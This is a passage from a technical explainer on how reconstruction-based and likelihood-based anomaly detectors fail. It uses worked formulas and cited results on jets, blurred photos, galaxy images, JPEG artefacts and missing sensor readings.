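| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shortening the code from 128 numbers to four raised the AUROC by more than 0.12 on both sets of X-rays. On the Brain Tumor data, the same change lowered it by almost 0.16, and with a one-number code, healthy scans tended to score higher than diseased ones. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of healthy MRI scans, which include slices at different heights. They found the best code length by testing each model on labelled anomalies, which most users don't have, a limitation they acknowledge.

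Bouman and Heskes found a more basic limit. They chose a two-number code for their digit experiments so that the network could not copy everything, but it still rebuilt non-digits almost perfectly. A short code reduces the number of dimensions of the learned range, but it doesn't determine where that range lies. For example, a one-dimensional curve drawn through the normal data can continue past the last point or cross an empty gap.

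### Too broad and too narrow

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe how a model whose learned range is too broad rebuilds anomalies and misses them, while one whose range is too narrow can't rebuild some valid data and raises false alarms.

Suppose the normal data in a three-dimensional space lie on two lines, with points of the form $(a, 0, 0)$ or $(0, b, 0)$. A machine with two modes might produce such data. A linear model that rebuilds both lines must also rebuild every sum of points on them, so its range is the whole plane $(a, b, 0)$. It detects $(0, 0, 3)$, which lies off the plane, but rebuilds $(3, 3, 0)$ perfectly, even though that point is 3 away from both lines. Yamaç and colleagues call this "join blindness", because the plane is the smallest flat space that joins the two lines. If the model is limited to one dimension,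 it may rebuild only the first line, and then every normal point with a large $b$ raises a false alarm.

A non-linear model can, in principle, learn a range made up of only the two lines. No other range that contains all the normal data is better, because adding points to a range can only bring anomalies closer to it. In a small test of this kind, a linear model with a two-number code had an AUROC of 0.456, and one with a one-number code had 0.422. A ReLU network with a two-number code separated the anomalies perfectly.

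The argument is based on the distance from an input to the nearest point in the range, but a real autoencoder doesn't always return that point, so its error can be larger than this distance but never smaller. An anomaly outside the range therefore always has some error, and one inside it can have a low error but doesn't have to.

### Push-pull training

Ordinary training gives the model no reason to leave out the plane between the lines. Yamaç and colleagues provide one by altering normal inputs. Let $x$ be a normal input, $\tilde{x}$ an altered version of it, and $\hat{x}$ the model's reconstruction of $\tilde{x}$. With $\text{dist}$ for the distance between two inputs, they add the following loss to the usual reconstruction error:

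$$\text{dist}(\hat{x}, x) + \max\bigl(0,\; m\,\text{dist}(\tilde{x}, x) - \text{dist}(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\bigr) .$$

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean original, and the second pushes it away from the altered input until the distance between them is at least $m$ times the size of the alteration. If the alteration has size 2 and $m = 1$, a model that copies the altered input has a loss of $2 + 2 = 4$. A model that removes half the alteration has a loss of $1 + 1 = 2$, and one that restores the original has a loss of zero.

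With $m = 0$, only the pull remains, and the method reduces to a denoising autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues got most of the benefit on standard benchmarks by $m = 2$ or 3. At these values, restoring the original still minimizes the loss, but overshooting it, away from the altered input, can minimize the loss too.

Their second idea is to train in stages. After training the first autoencoder, they freeze it and train another on its codes, again with the push-pull loss. The second stage is meant to remove parts of the range that the first stage should have left out. Its only input is the code, so it can't recover an anomalous detail that the first encoder discarded.

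For the main test they reproduced Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7, and used the other seven digits as anomalies. They then changed it step by step:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reproduced model, two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, second stage, no push-pull | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, push-pull, one stage | 0.897 |
| Nine-number code, push-pull, two stages | 0.909 |
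| The same with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty and masked inputs | 0.929 |

The longer code accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063, or about 43%, so a code of two numbers made the range too narrow for these digits. Push-pull in a single stage added only 0.004, no more than the typical variation between training runs. A denoising autoencoder reached 0.895. Most of the remaining gain required the second stage and the sparsity penalty, which encourages the model to use few code entries at a time, but neither helped without push-pull.

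A detector can give a very low score to an artificial image, such as Bouman and Heskes's constructed non-digit, and still rank most real anomalies above normal inputs, as the reproduced model's 0.866 shows.

The benefit of the second stage depended on which digits were normal. When the model had to detect 1 among seven normal digits, the second stage raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816. Adding the sparsity penalty, which helped with 4, 5 and 7, lowered that result to 0.782. In another set, where 1 was a normal digit, the second stage raised the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.922. A user without labelled anomalies would not know which combination to choose.

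In a further analysis with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, Yamaç and colleagues flagged an image if either its reconstruction error or the change the second stage made to its code was unusually high. They set the thresholds so that they flagged about 5% of normal images. The reconstruction error flagged 88% of the 8s but only 12% of the 1s. The change in the code flagged 58% of the 1s, many of which the second stage had turned into something like a 7. This fits the geometric account, in which a 1 lies in the overly broad range between the normal digits and an 8 lies outside it. The AUROCs in the table use only the reconstruction error.

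### Other ways to restrict the range

Researchers have proposed several other remedies, which differ in what they restrict and what they cost:

| Remedy | Mechanism | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module | The decoder receives a blend of stored normal codes instead of the encoder's own code | Worse reconstruction of normal data and more difficult training |
| Latent-density term | The score also rises when a code is unlike the codes of normal data | Misses anomalies whose codes are close to normal ones |
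| Normalized autoencoder | Training searches for low-error regions without data and raises the error there | Requires sampling during training, and the search can miss regions |
| Synthetic anomalies | Training teaches the model to reject or repair altered normal inputs | Depends on how well the alterations resemble real anomalies |

A memory module restricts the range most directly, because the decoder can only combine patterns that the memory holds. Bouman and Heskes warn that this makes the model much worse at reconstructing inputs. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, adding a memory module to an autoencoder with a 16-number code raised the AUROC on the RSNA X-rays from 0.675 to 0.696 but lowered it on BraTS2021 from 0.826 to 0.639. A plain autoencoder with the best code length matched or beat the memory module and a VAE on all four datasets, but it had an advantage because Cai and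 colleagues tuned the code length only for that model.

A latent-density term does not change the range. Like a VAE's code penalty, it can detect an input far out along a straight continuation of the range. It is less effective for inputs between two neighbouring classes, such as the mixture of 0 and 1, whose code lay close to those of real digits. On CIFAR-10, with each of the ten classes used in turn as the normal class, Yamaç and colleagues list average AUROCs of 0.544 for a well-known latent-density model and 0.585 for a memory model. Their own plain autoencoder scored 0.690, and their two-stage push-pull model scored 0.717. Differences between the networks may explain part of these gaps, but neither remedy reliably improves on a well-chosen plain autoencoder.

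Of the four methods, only normalized autoencoders search for abnormal inputs that the model rebuilds well. The search isn't limited to inputs near the normal ones, but the method worked less well on the jet images of Das and colleagues than in two dimensions.

Synthetic anomalies are easier to produce but require a guess about future faults. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls it a severe drawback that their distribution must match the unknown distribution of real anomalies. Bouman and Heskes point out that autoencoders trained to remove synthetic noise perform well on benchmarks, but that the published results don't show how much of the gain comes from rebuilding fewer distant anomalies.

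Push-pull training has the same limitation, although it uses alterations to shape the range rather than as examples of anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues prove that if the push term for an altered input is at most $\varepsilon$, the error on that input is at least $m\,\text{dist}(\tilde{x}, x) - \varepsilon$. The guarantee covers only alterations sampled during training. A digit image of 28 × 28 pixels can change in 784 independent directions, and no practical set of alterations covers all their combinations. Good results can still carry over to new kinds of damage, as they did in tests on blurred photographs, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. An alteration may also produce a valid input, and the push then trains the model to reject normal data.

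More alterations would not fix a poorly chosen distance measure. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, the reconstruction error and the change in the code together missed 87% of the 9s. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to measuring distance pixel by pixel, because a handwritten 9 can be very close to a normal digit by that measure.

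## Why simple inputs score low and noisy ones score high

The squared error adds up everything in an input that the model fails to reproduce. A good model can't predict random noise, so it leaves the noise out of its reconstruction, which raises the score. An input with little detail tends to score low because there is less for the model to miss. A noisy photograph of a product with no defects can therefore score higher than a clean photograph of a faulty one, and an anomaly that has less detail than the normal data can score lowest of all.

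### The noise floor

Suppose that clean normal inputs lie in a flat subspace with $d$ dimensions, inside a space with $D$ dimensions, and that the model projects every input onto this subspace. Measurement adds independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to each of the $D$ numbers. The noise has the same variance in every direction. The part inside the subspace survives in the reconstruction, and the part in the other $D-d$ directions becomes error:

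$$\mathbb{E}\,|x-\hat{x}|^2 = (D-d)\,s^2 .$$

If an anomaly is also displaced from the subspace by a perpendicular distance $a$, its expected error is $a^2 + (D-d)s^2$.

An image of 28 × 28 pixels has $D = 784$. With $d = 32$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 7.5 to the expected error, and noise of 0.2 adds 30.1. An anomaly with a displacement of length 3 and noise of 0.1 scores about 16.5, so a normal image with noise of 0.2 easily outranks it. Random variation would almost never change this ranking, because with Gaussian noise the two scores have standard deviations of only about 0.7 and 1.6. The normal image already scores higher on average when its noise reaches 0.15, which could happen if the light in a factory gets worse.

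Noise causes trouble mainly when its level differs between inputs. If the level is 0.1 throughout, normal scores vary around 7.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the anomaly's extra 9 stands out clearly. A better model can't remove the error floor set by noise. A longer code lowers it, but only by letting the model copy more of the noise, which also makes it easier to copy anomalies.

Comparing an input's error with the errors of its neighbours in the latent space, as Goodge and colleagues propose, doesn't help in this example. Only 32 of the 784 noise directions affect the code, so a noisy image has nearly the same code as a clean one, and its neighbours will mostly be clean.

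*Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) reports that rebuilt versions of real spectra keep the overall shape and the common absorption lines but look smoother and cleaner than the originals. The differences are probably mostly measurement noise and data-processing artefacts. If so, the same star would score higher when observed under worse conditions.

### An autoencoder that fails when the roles are swapped

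Complexity bias is the tendency to reconstruct simple inputs better than complex ones, regardless of the training data. It follows from the feature model used earlier, in which each omitted feature adds to the error only when the input contains it. An input with none of the omitted features has zero error, even if it came from a different process than the training data.

In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for particle jets. Ordinary jets, which come from light quarks and gluons, usually concentrate their energy in a few central pixels. A top quark decays into three parts that each start a smaller jet, so its image is more complex. Finke and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder with a 32-number code on 100,000 images of ordinary jets, each 40 × 40 pixels. With top-quark jets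 as the anomalies, its AUROC was 0.912.

They then trained the same network on top-quark jets and used ordinary jets as the anomalies. The AUROC fell by 0.55 to 0.365, which is worse than guessing. At a false positive rate of 10%, the first detector caught 67.8% of the anomalies and the second caught 6.6%, while flagging jets at random would catch about 10%.

The network trained on top-quark jets rebuilt them better than the network trained on ordinary jets did, and it rebuilt ordinary jets worse, but the effect was too small to outweigh the difference in complexity. Finke and colleagues followed the reconstruction of one top-quark jet during training to find out why. After one pass through the data, the network returned roughly the average top-quark image. After about 100 passes, it rebuilt the four brightest pixels very well but still failed to reproduce most of the dimmer ones. By then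 the dimmer pixels caused most of the error, and further training changed little.

Such a network has little to get wrong in an image with few non-zero pixels. In both versions, the error rose with the number of non-zero pixels, and ordinary jets have fewer of these on average. But the pixel count doesn't explain all of the bias, because even among images with the same number of non-zero pixels, the network trained on top-quark jets reconstructed ordinary jets better than top-quark jets. Finke and colleagues attribute this to the simpler structure of ordinary jets.

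The original AUROC of 0.912 is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned what ordinary jets look like. It reconstructed both kinds of jet poorly, and it detected anomalies well because the anomalous images in that test happened to be harder to reconstruct.

### Role-swapping as a general test

Finke and colleagues propose repeating a benchmark with the normal and anomalous classes exchanged. A score that ignores the training data, such as the number of non-zero pixels, ranks the two classes the same way in both runs, so its two AUROCs always add up to 1 (for example, 0.9 and 0.1). If the sum exceeds 1, the excess must come from training. A large gap between the two AUROCs indicates a bias towards one kind of anomaly.

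For the jets, the sum is 1.28, so the excess is 0.28. (Finke and colleagues calculate the same quantity as the area between two ROC curves.) They tried to increase it by making dim pixels brighter relative to bright ones, so that the network would pay attention to more of each image. They applied a function to every pixel and then rescaled the image so that its pixels again added up to 1:

| Change to pixel intensities | AUROC, top-quark jets as anomalies | AUROC, roles swapped | Gap | Excess of the sum over 1 |
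|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Logarithmic | 0.840 | 0.662 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| All non-zero pixels made equal | 0.404 | 0.704 | −0.30 | 0.11 |

The fourth root almost closes the gap, but it makes the detector considerably worse at the original task. None of the swapped detectors in the table did better than flagging images with few non-zero pixels, even though the fourth root appears to give a detector that works in both directions. Finke and colleagues also tried a loss that smears both images before comparing them, so that a slightly misplaced pixel adds less to the error. With this loss and remapped intensities, the swapped detectors came very close to the performance of the pixel count.

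The remapping had mostly reversed the bias. In the extreme case, an image's $N$ non-zero pixels are all equal and add up to 1, so each has the value $1/N$ and their squares add up to $1/N$. That sum is now 0.05 for an image with 20 non-zero pixels and 0.02 for one with 50, so the sparser image can have the larger error. The swapped detectors found ordinary jets largely because sparse images had become harder to rebuild. The network with fourth-root intensities rebuilt top-quark jets better on average than ordinary jets only among images with fewer than 40 non-zero pixels, and the difference was small even there.

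Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a detector that fails has a bias, while one that passes may just have a bias that suits both tasks. Finke and colleagues warn that good values on both measures don't guarantee that a detector will find other anomalies. Swapping also requires enough examples of the second class to train on, and real faults are rarely common enough, though two kinds of ordinary product could be used instead. The bias may be welcome if the user only cares about anomalies that are more complex than the normal data.

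*A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (Dillon, Favaro and colleagues, 2022) repeated the swap with a different set-up, including slightly blurred jet images and a three-number code. Its plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.579 on the swapped task, which is still poor but better than the 0.365 of Finke and colleagues, so the severity of the bias depends on such choices. A normalized autoencoder, whose training also raises the error on inputs unlike the training data, reached almost 0.9 and did about equally well in both directions.

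The bias also appears outside images. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* describes each jet by eight numbers, such as its mass and width. The anomalies are semivisible jets, hypothetical jets in which some particles escape the detector. A plain autoencoder passed the swap test in only one direction, while the improved model could flag top-quark jets after training on semivisible ones. The improved model compares its own samples with the training data in every update, so training can be up to ten times slower than for an earlier normalized autoencoder.

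### Blurred photographs and silent networks

Blurring a photograph makes it simpler without changing its subject. Suppose a linear model keeps coarse patterns and drops fine ones, and an image contains the dropped patterns with strengths $z_j$. Blurring multiplies each strength by a factor $g_j$ between 0 and 1, so the error changes from $\sum_j z_j^2$ to

$$\sum_j g_j^2 z_j^2 .$$

Blur that halves all the fine detail cuts the error to a quarter. A detector meant to find blurred photographs would then give them lower anomaly scores than sharp ones.

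Yamaç and colleagues observed this in a large VAE taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They did not retrain it on their own photographs. They measured how well it rebuilt each image by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixels between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error}) ,$$

in decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB means that the error falls by a factor of ten. On 200 sharp video frames, the average was 27.59 dB. On strongly blurred versions of the same frames, it was 37.01 dB, which corresponds to an error almost nine times smaller.

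Over seven tests with blurred images, the VAE's average AUROC was 0.133. In the five tests on video frames, the AUROC fell steadily from 0.355 for the mildest blur to 0.035 for the strongest. Each blurred frame had a sharp counterpart in the test, so a difference in subject matter can't explain these low values.

Adding noise, by contrast, raised the error. On 24 photographs, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 lowered the VAE's PSNR from 26.49 to 18.86 dB, and the error separated noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The error therefore detects damage that adds detail, but it is lower for images that have lost detail than for clean ones. The noise-floor formula predicts the drop in PSNR fairly well. The VAE's code has about 1/48 as many numbers as the image, so nearly all the noise should end up in the error. Adding that contribution to the error on clean images predicts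 a mean squared error of about 0.0117; the measured value was about 0.0130.

An ordinary autoencoder avoided the reversal but was hardly more useful, with an average AUROC of 0.568 on blur. Its code was three-quarters the size of the image, so it copied sharp and blurred frames almost perfectly, at around 63 dB. Push-pull training, which penalises the model for copying altered inputs, raised the average to 0.889, and a second stage raised it to 0.903. The training alterations included artificial blur, so these models were trained on something close to the test. Even so, both did worse than the ordinary autoencoder on the mildest blur, with AUROCs of about 0.60 compared with 0.73.

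The simplest anomaly is a signal that stops. In *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection*, Adebayo (2025) trained an autoencoder on records of the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to announce routes to each other, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on held-out normal traffic. The detector flagged 98% of the records in an artificial storm of chaotic route changes, but none from a 2005 power cut in Moscow or the 2003 Slammer worm attack. Errors during both events were close to zero and below the median for normal traffic.

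Adebayo argues that the power cut silenced routers and the worm overloaded them, so the collector received hardly any updates and the autoencoder could easily rebuild a run of near-zero values. He designed the storm to be easy to detect, so the 98% mainly confirms that the program worked. The two real events are better evidence, although the silence is partly inferred, especially for Slammer. A simple alarm for missing updates would catch a real silence without an autoencoder.

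### The same reversal in likelihood models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model that estimates density directly has the same problem. They trained Glow, an invertible network that calculates an exact density for each image, on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

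They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. With 3,072 values per image, the log density of house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average, even though the model had not been trained on them. The same reversal occurred when they trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It also appeared in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. It was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

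The effect was one-sided, as with the jets. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference for a restricted version of Glow, using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

A Gaussian distribution shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Take 3,072 independent variables with mean zero and variance 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every variable is zero. A random draw has a squared distance from the centre of about 3,072, so its log-density is lower than the centre's by half that, about 1,536. If the variables were pixel values measured from their mean, a uniform grey image would have the highest density, but random draws would almost never come close to it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) gives this as one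 explanation of the failures: the density can be high outside the typical set, the region that contains almost all the probability. Another explanation it mentions is that likelihoods depend mostly on low-level features that different datasets share, and hardly on what an image depicts.

Eight years later, researchers have many partial remedies but no general one. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites the "likelihood paradox" as a reason to develop new methods, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes an entropy-based remedy for models like Glow. The problem seems to occur mainly with images. The reversal is rare in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why. Reconstruction error can still be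 biased on such data, as it was on jets described by only eight numbers.

### Correcting for complexity

An obvious correction is to subtract a measure of how complex the input is. For likelihood models, Serrà and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using the length $L(x)$ of the input in bits after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG file:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x) .$$

Suppose the compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and 3 for a house number (both figures are invented for illustration). With Glow's densities, the corrected scores are about −1.0 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, so the house number now scores higher, as it should.

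Reconstruction error isn't measured in bits, so a user would instead compare each error with those of normal inputs of similar complexity. The result depends on how the user measures complexity. Comparing jets with equal numbers of non-zero pixels would not have fixed the swapped detector of Finke and colleagues, which still reconstructed ordinary jets better when the pixel counts matched. The correction can also remove the evidence the user needs. If a machine's vibration signal goes flat, its low complexity is the sign of the fault, and there may be no normal signal simple enough for comparison.

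Likelihood ratios use a second model in place of the compressor. One version trains this model on copies of the normal data, altered in ways meant to destroy the meaningful content but keep low-level properties such as smoothness. The score is the second model's log-density minus the first's, so the contributions of features to which both models assign equal likelihood cancel.

The weakness is that the results depend on which alteration is used. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested four alterations with models trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers at nine brightness levels as anomalies. With one alteration, the AUROC fell from 0.995 for the darkest images to 0.312 for the brightest. With random alterations, it was 0.050 at normal brightness. The best of the four averaged 0.901, slightly above the 0.894 of the paper's own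 method, but a user without examples of anomalies would have no way to know which one to choose.

Other corrections avoid the second model but require more computation. Likelihood regret adjusts a VAE's encoder to fit the input being tested and measures how much the likelihood improves, which requires a separate optimisation for every input. Another method trains several models and penalises inputs whose likelihood varies between them, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

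Typicality tests flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The equivalent for reconstruction error is a second threshold that flags very small errors. This would catch most of the strongly blurred frames that the VAE of Yamaç and colleagues ranked as least anomalous. But it would also falsely flag simple normal inputs, such as a photograph of a clear sky, and miss simple anomalies with enough noise to raise their error to an ordinary level.

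### Correcting for noise with a predicted variance

A decoder can also predict how far off its reconstruction is likely to be. For each value $x_j$, it produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the score is the negative log-likelihood of the input:

$$s(x) = \frac12\sum_j\left(\frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} + \log\sigma_j^2 + \log 2\pi\right) .$$

Averaging this over several random draws of the code gives the reconstruction probability, which An and Cho introduced in 2015. Despite its name, it is a negative log-probability, so higher means more anomalous. Unlike the fixed weights $\tau_j$ described earlier, $\sigma_j$ can differ from one input to the next. In a photograph, for example, the decoder can predict a large $\sigma_j$ for pixels showing grass, because it can't reproduce the position of every blade, and a small one for pixels showing a plain wall.

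For the two noisy images from the start of this section, suppose the decoder correctly predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 for the normal image and 0.1 for the anomaly. Dividing the expected errors by the variances gives $30.1/0.04 = 752$ for the normal image and $16.5/0.01 \approx 1{,}650$ for the anomaly, so the anomaly now correctly scores higher.

The full score still gets the order wrong. Leaving out the constant, it is about −886 for the normal image and −979 for the anomaly, because the term $\log\sigma_j^2$ adds up over 784 pixels and is much larger for the noisier image. The formula is correct. A noisy image does have a lower density, because noise can take so many forms that each one is improbable. To find displaced inputs and not noisy ones, the score should therefore omit the logarithm. It has to stay in the training loss, where it stops the decoder from predicting an enormous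 variance for everything.

Without the logarithm, an overestimated variance can hide an anomaly. If the decoder also predicts $\sigma_j = 0.2$ for the anomaly, its score drops to $16.5/0.04 \approx 413$, far below the normal image's 752. Nothing in training prevents this, because the decoder has never had to predict its error on an anomaly. Restoring the logarithm only partly fixes the problem. For a residual of size $r$, the score is lowest when $\sigma_j = |r|$, where it grows only with $\log|r|$. Making the residual ten times as large then adds only 2.3 to the score, whereas it would multiply a plain squared error by 100.

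A variance that is too small causes false alarms instead, as with the fixed weights, and setting a minimum for $\sigma_j$ again limits them. The decoder also has to estimate the noise level from the code, so it can't adapt to a noisy camera unless the code includes the information that the image is noisy.

*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* adds the code penalty to this score and tests the sum on 10,000 simulated trips by 1,000 people, with artificial errors in some records. The VAE caught 30% of the errors, compared with 29% for the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that uses only the means and covariances of the variables. Detection rose to 48% when the model also learned how each person's trips differed from everyone else's, so most of the improvement came from a better model of normal travel.

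## Errors caused by data artefacts and under-represented groups

A replaced sensor, a new file format or a different group of patients can raise the reconstruction error even when nothing of interest has happened. For PCA, a short formula gives the size of the rise. Suppose a model fitted to data with mean $\mu$ scores inputs from a new source with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $Q$ be the projection onto the directions that the model drops. The average summed squared error for the new source is

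$$\mathbb{E}\,|x-\hat{x}|^2 = |Q(m-\mu)|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma) .$$

The first term is the squared distance from the source's mean to the retained subspace, and the second is the source's total variance in the dropped directions. Both can grow even when there is no fault.

Suppose 20 temperature sensors in a plant rise and fall together, and each also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If a model keeps only the common movement, its squared error, summed over the sensors, averages 19 × 0.25 = 4.75. If a technician replaces one sensor with one that reads 3 degrees too high, the average rises to 13.3 and stays there. If a new control unit adds 3 degrees to all 20 readings, the error doesn't change, because the model treats the shift as common movement. A low error therefore doesn't prove that the instruments still work as they did during training.

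### Unusual galaxies and nearby bright stars

Storey-Fisher, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly detection in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy images with generative adversarial networks*, searched 942,782 images from a large sky survey for unusual galaxies. They had no labels and trained on all the images. They first removed objects that the survey's software had flagged for problems such as a saturated central pixel, and kept only objects in a narrow brightness range so that the models would not flag objects merely for being bright.

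The researchers compared three scores. The first was the sum of absolute pixel errors from an autoencoder with a 64-number code. The other two came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. For each galaxy, they searched for the closest image the generator could produce, then measured how much the two images differed in their pixels and in the discriminator's internal features. They called a score high if it was more than three standard deviations above the mean.

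The pixel-based scores mostly flagged bad images. Images with high autoencoder scores included grainy noise and some optical artefacts, and those with high generator scores included many empty images. The feature-based score flagged a larger share of real oddities, such as merging galaxies and regions of extreme star formation. Storey-Fisher and colleagues present 45 interesting images from the 13,477 with high feature-based scores. Only 11 of the 45 also had a high generator score, and only two a high autoencoder score. This comparison favours the feature-based score because all 45 images were chosen from its high-scoring list.

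Even the feature-based score depended heavily on nearby bright stars and overlapping objects. Of its high-scoring images, 44.6% lay in regions affected by bright stars, compared with 8.5% of all images. Images in these regions were nearly nine times as likely to score high as images elsewhere (7.5% against 0.9%). Images in which the light of neighbouring objects overlapped strongly made up 32% of the high-scoring group but 4.6% of the full sample.

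Some of these correlations reflect both artefacts and real signals. The median radius of the high-scoring objects was about 2.5 arcseconds, five times that of the full sample. Software that fails to separate overlapping objects can greatly overestimate their radius, but large galaxies also show real structure, such as spiral arms, that most training images lack. Leaving out every region near a bright star would remove many artefacts, but also any unusual galaxies there. A survey team that wants to remove bad images would also want satellite streaks flagged.

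### Compressed photographs and generated images

An image's file format can change its reconstruction error without visibly changing the picture. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns, and rounds each strength to a multiple of a step size $\Delta$. If a linear model drops a pattern whose strength varies around zero with variance $v$, the pattern adds $v$ to the average error. Rounding raises this contribution to about $v + \Delta^2/12$ when the strengths are usually much larger than $\Delta$, but removes it when they are much smaller, because they are rounded to zero.

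Compression can move the score in either direction. With a quantisation step of 10, the variance of a pattern with a standard deviation of 20 rises from 400 to about 408, while the variance of one with a standard deviation of 1 falls from 1 to almost zero. Strong compression often acts like blur because it removes much of the fine detail, but it also creates visible edges between blocks, which a model trained on uncompressed images may fail to rebuild.

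In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied how compression affects detectors of AI-generated images. Their detectors were ordinary classifiers that did not use reconstruction error. In GenImage, a large benchmark for this task, the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are uncompressed. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising compression.

To test for this, Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed photographs of real faces and compressed them by increasing amounts. A detector trained on one part of GenImage classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real. At a JPEG quality of 95, which is very light compression, the figure rose to 94.8%, and at a quality of 60 it reached 100%. These photographs contained no traces of an image generator that compression could have destroyed, so the detector must have treated compression itself as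 a sign of a real photograph.

Detectors could also use image size to tell generated images from photographs, because each generator produces images of a fixed size while the photographs vary. Grommelt and colleagues retrained their detectors on real and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, although the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when a detector trained on Stable Diffusion images was tested on images of the same size from another generator, Wukong. The original benchmark had probably overstated how well detectors transferred between these two generators.

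DIRE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, rebuilds an image with a diffusion model and examines the difference between the original and the copy. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. The idea is that they rebuild generated images better than real photographs, so here a low error points to the anomalous class, generated images. DIRE's dataset combines JPEG photographs with uncompressed generated images. Its results on that dataset were nearly perfect but, as Grommelt and colleagues note, declined drastically on GenImage. Compression alone can't explain that decline, because GenImage has the same mismatch. Grommelt and colleagues did not test DIRE, so their experiments don't show how much of its early success came from file formats.

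A fair test needs real and generated images in the same format. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one dataset in which both are uncompressed and another in which the generated images are JPEG-compressed at a quality close to that of the real ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) instead lists results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images, so readers can see whether a detector's performance depends on a difference in format.

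### Missing readings

When a sensor drops out, the summed reconstruction error has fewer terms. Suppose a machine has ten channels, each with an average absolute error of 0.2. The errors add up to 2 when all ten channels report but to 0.4 when only two do, so a fault during a dropout could go unnoticed. Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *NV-Tesseract-AD* by dividing the sum at each time step by the number of channels with a reading. They give this bias as a reason for their design but did not measure its effect.

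Dividing the total reconstruction error by the number of channels with readings keeps the expected score the same when readings are missing, but the score still varies more when there are fewer channels. Suppose the channels' errors are independent, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of their average is then 0.032 with ten channels and 0.071 with two. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.3 would flag about 0.08% of normal time steps with ten channels and about 8% with two. A detector for data with many gaps may therefore need a threshold that depends on the number of readings.

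Padding can cause a similar problem. Gautam and colleagues add zeros to records with fewer than 64 channels so that every record has the same width. If a score counted these zeros as real readings and the model rebuilt them perfectly, the average error of a two-channel record would shrink by a factor of 32.

Gautam and colleagues also warn that the error can be inflated if data is prepared differently in training and in use, for example if it is scaled differently or its extreme values are clipped differently. Their new model had a mean squared error of 1.62, compared with 3.66 for an earlier version with less consistent data preparation. But they also changed the training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preparation.

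Filling gaps in data with a fixed value can make them undetectable from the reconstruction error. In *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis*, Li, Ke and colleagues (2026) used software-extracted positions of body points, such as the nose and paws, from videos of mice. When one mouse hides another, some points are missing, and the researchers replaced them with zeros. Their model encodes each mouse's movement as a list of numbers and approximates that list by the sum of two entries from a learned codebook. The distance between the list and its approximation is an error in code space. A decoder also turns the approximation back into body positions, which gives an ordinary reconstruction error in input space.

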